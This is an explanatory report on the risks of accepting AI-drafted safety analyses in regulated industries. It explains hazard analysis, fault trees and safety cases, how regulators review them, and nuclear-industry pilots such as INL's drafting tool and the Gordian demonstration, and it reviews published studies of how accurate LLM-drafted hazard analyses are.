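# Risks of accepting AI-generated safety analyses in regulated industries

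## What is a safety analysis, and how do regulators use one?

A safety analysis is a structured study of how a system could cause harm and what prevents that harm. Engineers at companies that build aircraft, medical devices, nuclear reactors and other hazardous systems use these studies to find weak points in a design. The companies also write them for a regulator, which wants to see them before it allows the system into service. The company that submits the evidence is called the applicant and is legally responsible for its contents. The certifier, who is either an employee of the regulator or someone to whom the regulator has delegated the task, decides whether the evidence is adequate.

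Engineers have begun to draft parts of this evidence with AI systems that generate text. When a certifier accepts such a draft, the risk depends on what the documents contain and how closely anyone checks them.

Most of the evidence comes in three kinds of document. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, and it records the causes, severity and controls for each. A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to combinations of basic failures, so that engineers can calculate how likely the event is. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many authors call it an assurance case.

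A small cooling system illustrates all three. A chemical reaction heats a steel vessel. Two pumps, side by side, push water through a single valve into a jacket around the vessel, and either pump alone moves enough water. A software controller reads the vessel's temperature, opens the valve when a production run heats up and closes it once the vessel is cool. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA engineers, uses the same layout of two pumps and a valve to drench a launch pad with water. The vessel, the controller and all the failure figures below are illustrative.

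### Hazard analysis

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that, combined with the worst conditions around it, will lead to a loss, meaning death, injury, damage or anything else the people concerned find unacceptable. For the cooling system, the hazard is a vessel above its temperature limit, and the loss is a burst vessel with people nearby. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the word differently. Its 2014 guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, lists "battery failure" among the hazards of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a controlled rate. Leveson and Thomas would call a failed battery the cause of a hazard.

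Hazard analyses are mostly long tables. Here is one row from each of three common methods, all for the cooling system. A real table would also include a severity rating in each row, and often a likelihood rating.

| Method | Starting point | Possible cause | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Deviation in the process: no flow of cooling water | Valve stays shut, or both pumps stop | Vessel overheats and may burst | Low-flow alarm; operator stops the reaction |
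| FMEA | Failure of a component: valve does not open | Corroded stem | No water reaches the vessel, though both pumps run | Monthly test of the valve |
| STPA | Unsafe control action: controller closes the valve while the vessel is hot | Sensor sits near the water inlet, where the metal cools first | Vessel heats up again without cooling | Second sensor at the hottest point |

In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, a team works through the process pipe by pipe and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to flow, temperature and pressure. In an FMEA, or failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst asks how each component can fail and traces the consequences forward. Whether an event is called a mechanism, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level of the analysis. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a valve that cannot open, which is an effect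 to an engineer studying the actuator, a failure mode to one studying the valve, and a mechanism to one studying the surrounding subsystem.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled. The analyst first names the losses and hazards, then draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. The third step is to find commands that could be unsafe, and the fourth is to work out why each might happen. Thomas's slides, *STPA Introduction* (2020), set out the third step as a table with one row per command and one column for each way it can go wrong. For example, the controller might not give the command "open the valve" when the vessel heats up, might give it while a maintenance worker has the pipe apart, or might give it too late, after the vessel has passed its limit. It might also stop the command too soon, so that the valve closes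 while the vessel is still hot.

In that last case, the third row of the table above, nothing has broken. The sensor reports its own temperature correctly, the controller follows its program and the valve moves as commanded. Leveson and Thomas explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, in the same way: the landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, which engineers had expected, but the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In an FMEA, analysts look for parts that fail, so they can miss accidents like these.

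Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They are leading advocates of the method, and they cite talks at STPA workshops for these comparisons, so the claim needs more support. STPA also produces a lot of documentation. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios to explain them.

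### A fault tree and its arithmetic

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction from an FMEA. The analyst picks one unwanted event, the top event, and works backwards to whatever could bring it about. To define the top event, Stamatelatos and colleagues advise, first say what success would be. For the cooling system, success means that the valve opens and at least one pump keeps running through a 100-hour production run. The top event is then "no cooling water reaches the vessel", and the tree is short:

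```
No cooling water reaches the vessel      [OR]
 ├── Valve fails to open
 └── Both pumps fail                     [AND]
      ├── Pump 1 fails
      └── Pump 2 fails
```

The words in brackets are gates. The event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate requires all of them. The water therefore stops if the valve fails or if both pumps fail. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that stop the water.

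The calculation needs a probability for each basic failure. If a pump fails at a constant rate, on average once in 10,000 hours of running, its failure rate λ is 0.0001 per hour. The probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which for 100 hours is 0.00995, or about 0.01. If the valve fails to open once in 1,000 attempts, its probability of failure is 0.001 per attempt.

If the failures are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities below an AND gate multiply:

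P(both pumps fail) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Below an OR gate they add, less the overlap where both events happen:

P(no water) = 0.001 + 0.0001 − (0.001 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

That is about one run in 900. The overlap is so small that most fault tree software ignores it and adds up the probabilities of the cut sets.

Suppose the plant's target is one failure in 1,000 runs. The design narrowly misses it, and the fault tree shows where to spend money. A third pump would cut the pumps' share of the risk from 0.0001 to 0.000001, but the valve accounts for nine tenths of the risk, so the total would only fall to 0.001001 and still miss the target. Adding a second valve alongside the first, instead of a third pump, would bring the total down to about 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 runs. Engineers value fault trees for results like this, which would hold even if the failure rates were somewhat wrong.

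The figure itself deserves less trust. It depends on the failures being independent, so a common-cause failure, such as a power cut that stops both pumps, would make the multiplication wrong. It also depends on the failure rates at the bottom of the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the possible sources of these rates, from records of the same component in real use down to standard reliability handbooks.

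Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree covers only the failures that lead to its one top event, and only those the analyst considers realistic. Under their ground rules, analysts also generally leave out failures of pipes and wiring, which are rare, and errors of commission, in which a person does something nobody foresaw, because such actions are endless in number. The calculation may therefore omit a worker shutting the wrong valve by mistake.

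For this reason they distrust very small results. They write that a top-event probability of one in a billion or lower is "fictitious" and generally shows only that the analyst has missed more likely routes to the event. Aviation nevertheless uses probabilities that small. Under official guidance for airliners, a failure condition that would destroy the aircraft should be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour, and applicants submit fault trees to show that they meet this limit.

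### From the numbers to a safety case

A fault tree gives the probability of one event. To argue that the system as a whole is safe enough to use, the applicant presents a safety case, which FDA describes as having three elements. A claim is a statement about a property of the system. Evidence is information relevant to the claim, such as test data, analyses or expert opinion. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. A large claim usually rests on smaller ones, so the safety case forms a hierarchy with evidence at the bottom.

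For the cooling system, now with its second valve, a very short safety case might look like this:

- **Goal 1.** The cooling system is acceptably safe for production runs of up to 100 hours.
  - *Context:* "acceptably safe" means that the vessel loses its cooling in fewer than one run in 1,000.
  - *Strategy:* show that the design controls each cause of lost cooling in the hazard analysis.
  - *Assumption:* the hazard analysis found every credible cause.
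  - **Goal 2.** Pump and valve failures stop the water in about one run in 10,000.
    - *Solution:* the fault tree.
  - **Goal 3.** The controller keeps at least one valve open for as long as the vessel is hot.
    - *Solution:* records of tests on the controller.

The labels come from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used way to draw such an argument. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering association, now maintains it. The club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) assigns each element a shape. Claims, called goals, go in rectangles. Strategies, which explain how a goal is linked to the goals below it, go in parallelograms. References to evidence, called solutions, go in circles, and assumptions go in ovals marked with an A. Arrows with solid heads run from each goal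 to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to context and assumptions. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished.

The diagram makes the reasoning visible but does not guarantee that it is true, as SCSC's standard states. The notation is useful because it helps a critical reader find gaps in the argument. In this example, both valves wait for the same command from the same controller, and if the command never comes, both stay shut. The fault tree does not include this failure. Goal 2 can therefore be true while the vessel overheats, so the plant's safety depends on Goal 3 and on what the controller tests covered, including whether anyone tested the controller with the sensor in the wrong place.

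Engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. Some defeaters directly contradict a claim, such as a test record showing that the controller closed the valve on a hot vessel. Others remove the support for a claim without contradicting it, such as the discovery that the failure rate used for the valves came from a different model of valve.

The hardest part of the example to defend is the assumption that the hazard analysis found every hazard, because no test can show that a list is complete. The FDA recommends that infusion pump makers write a separate argument on this point, called a "confidence case", which describes the techniques and procedures used in the hazard analysis.

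### Who writes, who assesses and who approves

The applicant writes the evidence in all three of the industries that matter most here. They differ in who assesses it.

In aviation, much of the assessment happens inside the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs in the United States, but it delegates many of the findings that certification requires. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the manufacturer's employees examine parts of the design and find, on the FAA's behalf, that they comply with the rules. The FAA supervises these employees and keeps some decisions for itself. Letting people paid by the applicant act for the regulator drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The European Union's agency approves the manufacturer's design organisation as a whole, requires it to check its own work independently, and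 decides according to risk which evidence the agency's specialists will examine.

In the United States, FDA's own staff review medical devices. The maker of a new infusion pump submits a description of the device, a hazard analysis, test results and, if it follows FDA's non-binding guidance, a safety case that ties them together. FDA then decides whether the pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The guidance includes eight tables of sample hazards and causes, from kinked tubes to pets that damage the pump, which FDA tells manufacturers to use as a starting point for their own analysis. FDA's reviewers also compare the arguments in the safety case with reports of what has happened to pumps in use. In the European Union, private firms designated by national governments, known as notified bodies, assess most higher-risk devices.

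A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States writes a safety analysis report, and usually supports it with a risk assessment that contains many fault trees. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the report, send written questions and publish their own evaluation. A standing committee of outside experts advises on major applications, and the commission, or senior staff acting for it, grants the licence. NRC reviewers need to understand fault trees, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the predecessor of the NASA manual, mentions a course on them that had by then reached more than 200 NRC staff and contractors. In Britain the operator writes a safety case, a group within the company but independent of the writers reviews it, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation decides whether to permit the work.

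Certifiers rarely redo these analyses. They choose parts to examine closely, usually where an error would do the most harm or where the design is new, and ask the applicant questions. The British nuclear regulator describes its assessment as sampling. NRC staff sometimes run their own calculation on an important point, but they don't rebuild the applicant's whole set of fault trees.

Safety cases are hard to review partly because they are long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run past 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Most reviewers also know the system far less well than the people who built it, but authors tend to write as if reviewers knew just as much. Yu and colleagues add that reviewers who must search hundreds of pages for the argument may end up commenting on its presentation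 instead of its substance.

Sampling can still find serious errors if the reviewer asks the right questions. In the GSN standard's procedure, a reviewer first makes sure they understand the argument, then checks the form of the diagram, then checks that the argument is expressed fully enough to judge, and only then tries to defeat it. For fault trees, Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest several checks that a person can make without building a new tree. One is to trace the smallest cut sets on a drawing of the system to see whether those failures would cause the top event. Another is to look up past failures of similar equipment and ask why any of them are missing from the tree. Both checks need information from outside the document, because the tree doesn't show which branches were left out.

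### LLMs, retrieval and automation bias

Almost everything described so far consists of text, tables and diagrams that software can write as text. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of text and generate text in response to instructions.

An LLM may have learned a lot about pumps in general, but it has no information about the pumps in a particular plant unless somebody supplies it. A common way to supply it is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search fetches passages from a chosen set of documents, such as the plant's drawings and maintenance records, and the LLM writes its answer from those passages.

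Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of doing one's own checks. For example, an engineer might read a computer-generated hazard table for a cooling system, find every row sensible, and never look at the drawing to see whether a row is missing.

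## Where is AI already drafting safety analyses?

The clearest public examples come from the American nuclear industry, where government laboratories and reactor companies have used LLMs to draft safety documents. For medical devices, cars and factories, the published work mostly describes research prototypes. It also matters whether a draft was submitted for approval, because a certifier has to accept or reject it only then. A company can use a tool internally for years without showing a regulator the tool's drafts.

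### How the tools work

The main nuclear tools combine retrieval-augmented generation with a fixed template. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government nuclear research centre, used one of them, Microsoft's Generative AI for Permitting. They had it draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for DOME, a building where companies will test small experimental reactors. The reactor in the chapter was hypothetical.

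The team first built a template. They took its outline from guidance by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and wrote a prompt for each section specifying what the LLM should cover and which source documents it should use. Safety analysts and design engineers helped choose the documents, which included plant system descriptions, engineering calculations, a hazard evaluation and an FMEA. Engineers had therefore already analysed the hazards, and the LLM had to find, select and summarise their results.

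The tool then splits every document into passages, either at a fixed length or where the meaning shifts. Users choose the length and let neighbouring passages overlap, so that a sentence such as "either pump alone is enough" is less likely to be separated from the one after it, "except during start-up". A second model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The Microsoft tool offers lists of 256 to 3,072 numbers.

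To write a section, the tool converts the request into a list of the same kind and looks for passages that match. Search systems like this usually score a match by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list for the request and p is the list for a passage. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their size. A score of 1 is the best possible match.

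A simplified example uses the cooling system with two pumps and two valves, and lists of only two numbers. The request "describe how the plant cools the vessel" becomes (1, 0). A passage about the pumps becomes (0.8, 0.6) and scores 0.8. A maintenance note, "valve 2 stays locked shut until March", doesn't mention cooling. It becomes (0.28, 0.96) and scores 0.28. If the user has set the tool to ignore anything that scores below 0.5, the LLM never receives the note. The LLM will then describe two working valves and cite a genuine document for each.

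Users of the Microsoft tool can set this threshold. They can also cap the number of documents and passages it fetches, and have it fetch the passages just before and after each match.

Several LLM agents share the writing. An agent is an LLM with a particular role and, often, access to software such as a search tool. In INL's set-up, an orchestrator agent divides up the work, a research agent looks for information, a third agent writes each section in several passes, and a fourth reviews it. The team also connected the tool to the project's engineering database and had to change the research agent's instructions so that it would search there before reporting that information was missing.

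Experts then correct the draft. Once everything is set up, the team can regenerate the chapter with little effort, which helps when a design keeps changing. INL's reviewers called their chapter an acceptable technical first draft, even though it came from GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The government cloud service that hosted the tool had not approved any model newer than the GPT-4 series.

### The Gordian demonstration

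On 26 March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced a larger test, in which Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, converted a safety analysis in the department's format into part of a licence application in the NRC's format. The department authorises experimental reactors on its own sites, but a commercial reactor needs an NRC licence. A company that starts with an experiment on a government site therefore has to present much of its safety evidence twice, and Gordian is meant to speed up the second submission.

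The finished document, for a generic gas-cooled reactor, had 208 pages and corresponded to chapter 5 of an application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Gordian worked from three expert-written safety analyses and could search federal regulations and the NRC's public document database. Experts had also prepared instructions for each step, called "skill modules". These specified what each section had to contain, which regulations applied, and how the LLM should check its own output, and they required it to write only what it could cite.

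Generating the document took about a day. The Department of Energy wrote that a team of people would typically need four to six weeks, but it did not report that any team had done the same conversion for comparison. The one-day figure also leaves out the time experts spent writing the skill modules beforehand and checking the result afterwards. Neither the department nor Nuclear News gives those hours, and an applicant would have to pay for them.

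One expert reviewed the document for accuracy, missing information and consistency. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Engineers use "Revision 0" for the first issue of a document, which they expect to correct and reissue. This is vague praise for a first draft, because a first issue can contain a few errors or many. The department was still developing a scoring scheme for Gordian's output, and it has published only a summary of the expert's opinion.

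The spokesperson did name one weakness, which was that Gordian had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. Suppose the vessel in the cooling example normally runs at 60 to 80 °C and is safe up to 120 °C. Both figures appear in the design documents near the word "temperature", so a citation to either would look right. If the draft gives 120 °C as the top of the operating range, the operators may run the vessel with no safety margin. The Department of Energy had described Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred", which is hard to reconcile with a mistake of this kind.

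The draft was also incomplete. The spokesperson blamed the preliminary safety analyses used to produce it, and said one advantage of Gordian was that it could identify missing or inconsistent information across them. This is reasonably seen as an advantage, because leaving a gap visible is safer than filling it with plausible but invented information. But since the draft was based on existing analyses, the demonstration tested how well a tool can reorganise them. The published account gives no evidence that Gordian would have found a hazard the original engineers had overlooked.

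The department presented this as a proof of concept, which used openly available documents. The next phase is a pilot in a secure computing environment, using approved safety analyses from companies that volunteer. The department also wants a working group with the NRC on AI-assisted licensing.

### Reactor companies and plant operators

Aalo Atomics, which plans to manufacture hundreds of small reactors a year, already uses a drafting tool for its licensing work. *Aalo Atomics Collaborates With Microsoft to Advance AI-driven Solutions in Nuclear* (Guidroz, 2025) announced the arrangement in November 2025. According to Microsoft's customer story *Aalo Atomics sees 92% cut in permit time with Azure* (2026), the tool can draft the foundation of a 2,000- to 3,000-page application in seconds and marks where it needs more information. Christine Riegler, Aalo's head of project development, adds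 that it doesn't make things up when it lacks an answer. At INL, however, a pre-release version of the same product gave Sinha Roy and colleagues a leak rate that no source document supported.

The customer story is evidence of internal use. Microsoft names no application that Aalo has submitted with the tool's help.

The Department of Energy's Idaho office approved the safety analysis for Aalo's experimental Aalo-X reactor on 30 April 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Licensing of US pilot SMRs advances*. This does not establish that a regulator has accepted an AI-drafted safety analysis. Aalo uses an AI drafting tool but may not have used it for this document, since its work with Microsoft also covers other tasks, including environmental reports and purchase orders.

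Two other projects were at least aimed at the NRC. *AI For Permitting* (Lacich), a set of slides by Microsoft and INL for an NRC workshop, lists pilots for the licence renewal of Idaho State University's small reactor and for Radiant's microreactor. The slides give no results for either.

No reactor applicant appears to have publicly identified its application as AI-drafted, so there is no known case of the NRC or the Department of Energy accepting such an application. Applicants may have used LLMs without disclosing it.

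Existing plants use AI more widely, but much of that use is search. In August 2026, three industry organisations and the company Atomic Canyon made an AI assistant available across the American fleet to help operators find information in very large document collections, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). NuScale, which designs small modular reactors, announced that month that it was deploying tools from the company Nuclearn to retrieve engineering information and licensing evidence, Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* describes how staff at Southern Nuclear, a plant operator, use AI agents in roles that include engineering and licensing, though the agents it singles out support maintenance teams.

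A search tool can still influence a safety analysis, because an engineer who relies on it may never see a document it fails to find. But the engineer remains the author and has to put the evidence together.

Under an American rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a nuclear plant may change its equipment or procedures without asking the NRC first, provided the change meets certain criteria. In slides on the NRC's website, Nuclearn asked whether AI could decide on its own if a change meets the criteria or only do the research for that decision, and whether the result would be good enough to use. The documents recording these decisions are far shorter than a licence application and attract less attention. But if an operator relied on a tool that wrongly cleared a change, the NRC would not review the change before it took effect.

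### Medical devices, aircraft and other industries

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on LLMs in safety engineering. FMEA was the most common subject, with 29 papers. Safety cases had 14, and fault trees and STPA had 10 each. Researchers relied mainly on carefully worded prompts in 38 papers and mainly on retrieval in 15. Another 26 papers discussed the idea without fully implementing it. The review cites only three papers that deal directly with the safety analysis of medical devices.

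Retrieval is particularly important for devices, because a particular pump's problems show up in its manufacturer's complaint records, software changes and test reports, which are mostly private. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore propose a system in which every hazard, cause or control that an LLM suggests comes with the assumptions behind it, a record of the expert's decision and links to the manufacturer's documents. They do not report any manufacturer using it.

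Some manufacturers may already be using LLMs to draft the risk files they send to the FDA or a notified body. This is hard for outsiders to check because companies keep most of these files confidential, and the research literature can't settle the question.

The position in aviation is no clearer. An aircraft maker's system safety assessment, which brings together its hazard analyses and fault trees, is also private. The aerospace study that Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite concerns the analysis of causes in manufacturing, which is a different task from showing a regulator that an aircraft is safe. It is unclear how much companies use AI to draft these assessments, or the hazard analyses for process plants, railways and buildings, and whether any regulator has accepted the results.

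Carmakers have published more about their experiments. *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from Volvo Cars and Swedish universities. The LLM receives a description of one function of a car and must identify the hazards itself, a much more demanding task than in INL's or Everstar's tools. The researchers chose a function that automatically steers around obstacles, partly because little had been published about it that GPT-4, the model they used, could have memorised.

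The prototype sends GPT-4 six prompts in turn and passes the results along without human intervention. GPT-4 first lists ways the function could malfunction, then invents 20 road layouts. It combines the two into detailed situations that could lead to harm, rates the severity of each with a reason, and writes a safety goal for any that could injure someone. Finally, it sorts the situations into four groups and picks five representative ones from each. Nouri and colleagues call the result a "version zero" for engineers to expand and correct. Team members judged the quality themselves and wanted outside experts to do so next.

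An early mistake in such a chain can affect every later step. If GPT-4 omits a malfunction at the first step, no later prompt will cover the situations in which that malfunction would be dangerous. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, an abstract about tools for hazard analysis in manufacturing, describes a more cautious design in which the LLM first expands a short account of the system into a fuller description and a set of requirements. Engineers review these before the LLM proposes any hazards. In a small test on a workplace that people share with machines, this took less expert effort than the usual workshops but produced a less complete list of hazards than experts did alone.

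### Why companies want this, and how much time it saves

NuScale's case shows the nuclear industry's motives for using AI. According to Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, licensing NuScale's reactor cost about $500 million and took seven years. He contrasts this with the $10 million target that the industry's research institute suggests and the 18-month target that a presidential order requires. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025), an earlier plan for INL's evaluation, notes that NRC staff spent more than 250,000 hours on the NuScale application, equivalent to more than 125 people working 2,000 hours each for a year, and had about two million pages to evaluate.

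The Prometheus project, led by INL, has received $60 million in public money over three years to halve the time and operating cost of reactor projects by using AI at every stage, including licensing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*.

Medical device makers face high costs and a shortage of safety experts, and both problems affect small companies most. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite a survey by German industry groups in which 91% of respondents named the cost of certification as a reason for withdrawing products from the European market. Carmakers are more concerned with speed, because they repeatedly update the software of automated cars and an update can require them to redo part of the hazard analysis.

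How much time and money the tools really save is much less certain. The published figures have very different foundations:

| Claimed saving | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One day instead of four to six weeks | Department of Energy | Reported time for the AI, typical time for people |
| Full hazard analysis of a car function in under a day | Nouri and colleagues | Reported time for the AI, before human review |
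| Less expert effort than workshops | SafeTRANS | One small test, no figure given |
| About 50% less effort on a safety analysis | Sinha Roy and colleagues, 2026 report | Expected saving, after experts had reviewed one chapter |
| Up to 50% less time for drafting and for review | Sinha Roy and colleagues, 2025 plan | Potential saving |
| Permits in four months instead of four years | Microsoft | Aalo's forecast |
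| 25% to 75% lower cost of compiling permit documents | Lacich | Microsoft's estimate |
| Up to 80% less time searching for information | Nuclear Engineering International | Company figure |

The two times of a day or less are the most reliable figures in the table, but they measure only how fast software produces text. An applicant needs to know the total time until the document is good enough to submit, including the experts' corrections. No figure in the table comes from timing that whole process with and without AI.

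Some of the estimates also became more definite as people repeated them. The 2025 plan said INL's approach might save "up to 50%", and the Department of Energy later cited the same potential saving, in almost the same words, as a finding of "a recent study". In the customer story, Aalo "anticipates" that permitting will take four months instead of four years, which is the source of the 92% figure, and expects to save $80 million a year once it is making hundreds of reactors annually. But on another page, Microsoft writes that Aalo "has reduced" the permitting process by 92%.

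Even a large saving in drafting time would leave most of NuScale's 250,000 hours unchanged, because NRC reviewers spent those hours. Faster drafting could even add to their work if applicants submitted longer documents or submitted them before they were ready. A spokesperson for the Department of Energy's nuclear office told Nuclear News that the office wants AI to write the drafts and experts to refine and review them. The NRC is also under pressure to move faster. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that an NRC official said in June 2026 that AI was already shortening the agency's reviews.

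## How accurate are AI-drafted safety analyses?

An AI draft saves little time if experts then have to find and fix its mistakes. Researchers have been counting those mistakes since early 2023, mostly in hazard analyses and mostly with models that their developers have since replaced. In the largest test of 2026 models, models with a few worked examples to follow almost always named the people a hazard could hurt, but they were poor at rating the risk. Measuring how many hazards an AI draft leaves out is harder, and nobody appears to have done it well.

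### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a draft that is right. Recall is the share of what matters that the draft contains. Suppose a plant has 50 real hazards, and an LLM lists 40 items, of which 30 are real hazards and 10 are mistakes:

precision = 30 / 40 = 75%

recall = 30 / 50 = 60%

An engineer can work out the precision by checking each of the 40 rows, but that check doesn't cover the 20 missing hazards.

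In a real plant, nobody knows that there are 50 hazards, so researchers compare the LLM's list with one written by experts. If the experts found 36 of the 50, and the LLM's list of 40 contains 27 of those 36, the researchers would report a recall of 27/36, or 75%. This overstates the true recall of 60% because the experts and the LLM both missed 11 hazards. The researchers would also report a precision of 27/40, or about 68%, which understates the true precision of 75% because it counts three real hazards that the experts missed as the LLM's mistakes. The overstated recall is more worrying, and it gets worse when the LLM and the experts miss the same hazards, which is plausible because LLMs learn partly from documents that experts wrote.

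In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, Siddique (2026) concludes that researchers cannot rigorously benchmark AI-generated safety analyses, and doubts that a correct list of hazards exists to compare them with. The severity of a hazard depends on the setting. A sudden arm movement by a care robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of a person with dementia. Siddique also argues that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, and that nobody can verify before a system enters service that the analysis found every way it could cause harm.

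That goes too far for some parts of the work. Testers can specify the setting, so the severity of the arm movement no longer depends on where the robot is, and they can report how often experts agree with each other. The objection about the missing hazards still holds, because neither step addresses it.

AI drafts are also hard to compare with industrial hazard analyses because companies rarely publish them. Liang and Sin (2026) gave this as their reason for relying on expert opinion in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*. Their system writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. An expert who spent two minutes on each row would need almost seven hours to check them, and the check would measure only precision, the share of those rows that are correct.

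Published examples are easier to get, but Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that an LLM may have seen them in training. A good score could then mean that the LLM remembered the published analysis. They recommend testing on unpublished or newly built cases, and measuring duplicates, unsupported claims and reviewer effort as well as coverage and correctness.

### Hazard analyses by older models

According to Siddique, an early experiment in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) found that 64% of an LLM's responses contained useful information. This figure measures how often the responses were useful and should not be read as an accuracy rate.

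Diemert and Weber, both experienced in STPA, used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to help with an STPA of a water heater. They described the heater in short sentences and then asked 78 questions, such as whether the controller could make the water dangerously hot by switching on the heater too early. They marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Of the answers, 64% contained at least something useful and 59% contained something incorrect. Only 35% of the words were both correct and useful.

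Errors also became more common as the system grew more complex. For the simplest version of the heater, 11% of the words were incorrect. The share rose to 17% for the middle version and 36% for the most complex, which was still very simple by industrial standards. One answer stated that the valve letting water into the tank does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out, even though the incoming water cools the tank.

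This experiment could not measure recall, because Diemert and Weber chose the questions. They also told ChatGPT that the dangerous events they had listed were the only ones. When they left that sentence out in preliminary trials, ChatGPT brought up other dangers, such as the water freezing.

Siddique reports a 2024 result by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT (GPT-4) wrote for an STPA needed correction by an expert. Siddique summarizes the result in one sentence, without naming the system being analyzed or saying whether the experts changed the meaning of these entries or only their wording. The figure is much more alarming if they changed the meaning.

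An AI-drafted safety analysis can fail completely because of its wording alone. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), slides from a workshop at MIT, the user uploaded Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* and asked ChatGPT for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the answers met the handbook's definition of a hazard. One was a malfunction of the thermal control system, which Leveson and Thomas would call a cause. A satellite engineer could still have found the answers useful, so their failure to meet the definition is weak evidence that ChatGPT knew little about satellites.

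In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues tested ChatGPT on safety analyses of a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They varied the prompts, the complexity of the input and how people and ChatGPT shared the work, and concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention. The 2025 journal version also makes the much bolder claim that ChatGPT has the potential to outperform human experts when people carefully design the process around it.

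The HAZOP results depend heavily on how the worksheets are scored. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini) the same prompt and the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments, then compared the models' worksheets with one that an expert had prepared. Every model scored above 86% on similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid in meaning.

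Both results can be true because safety tables are repetitive. For example, "valve sticks open" and "valve sticks shut" share most of their words but can have opposite consequences. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore consider BLEU, a common score that counts matching strings of words, insufficient for safety documents.

Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate among the four models, only about 13 of those would be valid, and an engineer would have to find them among the rest. Most of the safeguards were procedures. For the cooling system, that would mean many reminders for the operator to watch the temperature and few suggestions to fit a second valve.

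Siddique credits this HAZOP study to the wrong authors, which is a reason for some caution about the second-hand figure for STPA.

Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium describe newer trials, but their abstracts give no figures. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked system experts to judge an LLM's HAZOP of a portable water production system for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared LLM drafts of hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with experienced engineers' work. Seldon found both capabilities and limitations, and sees LLMs as aiding experts rather than replacing them.

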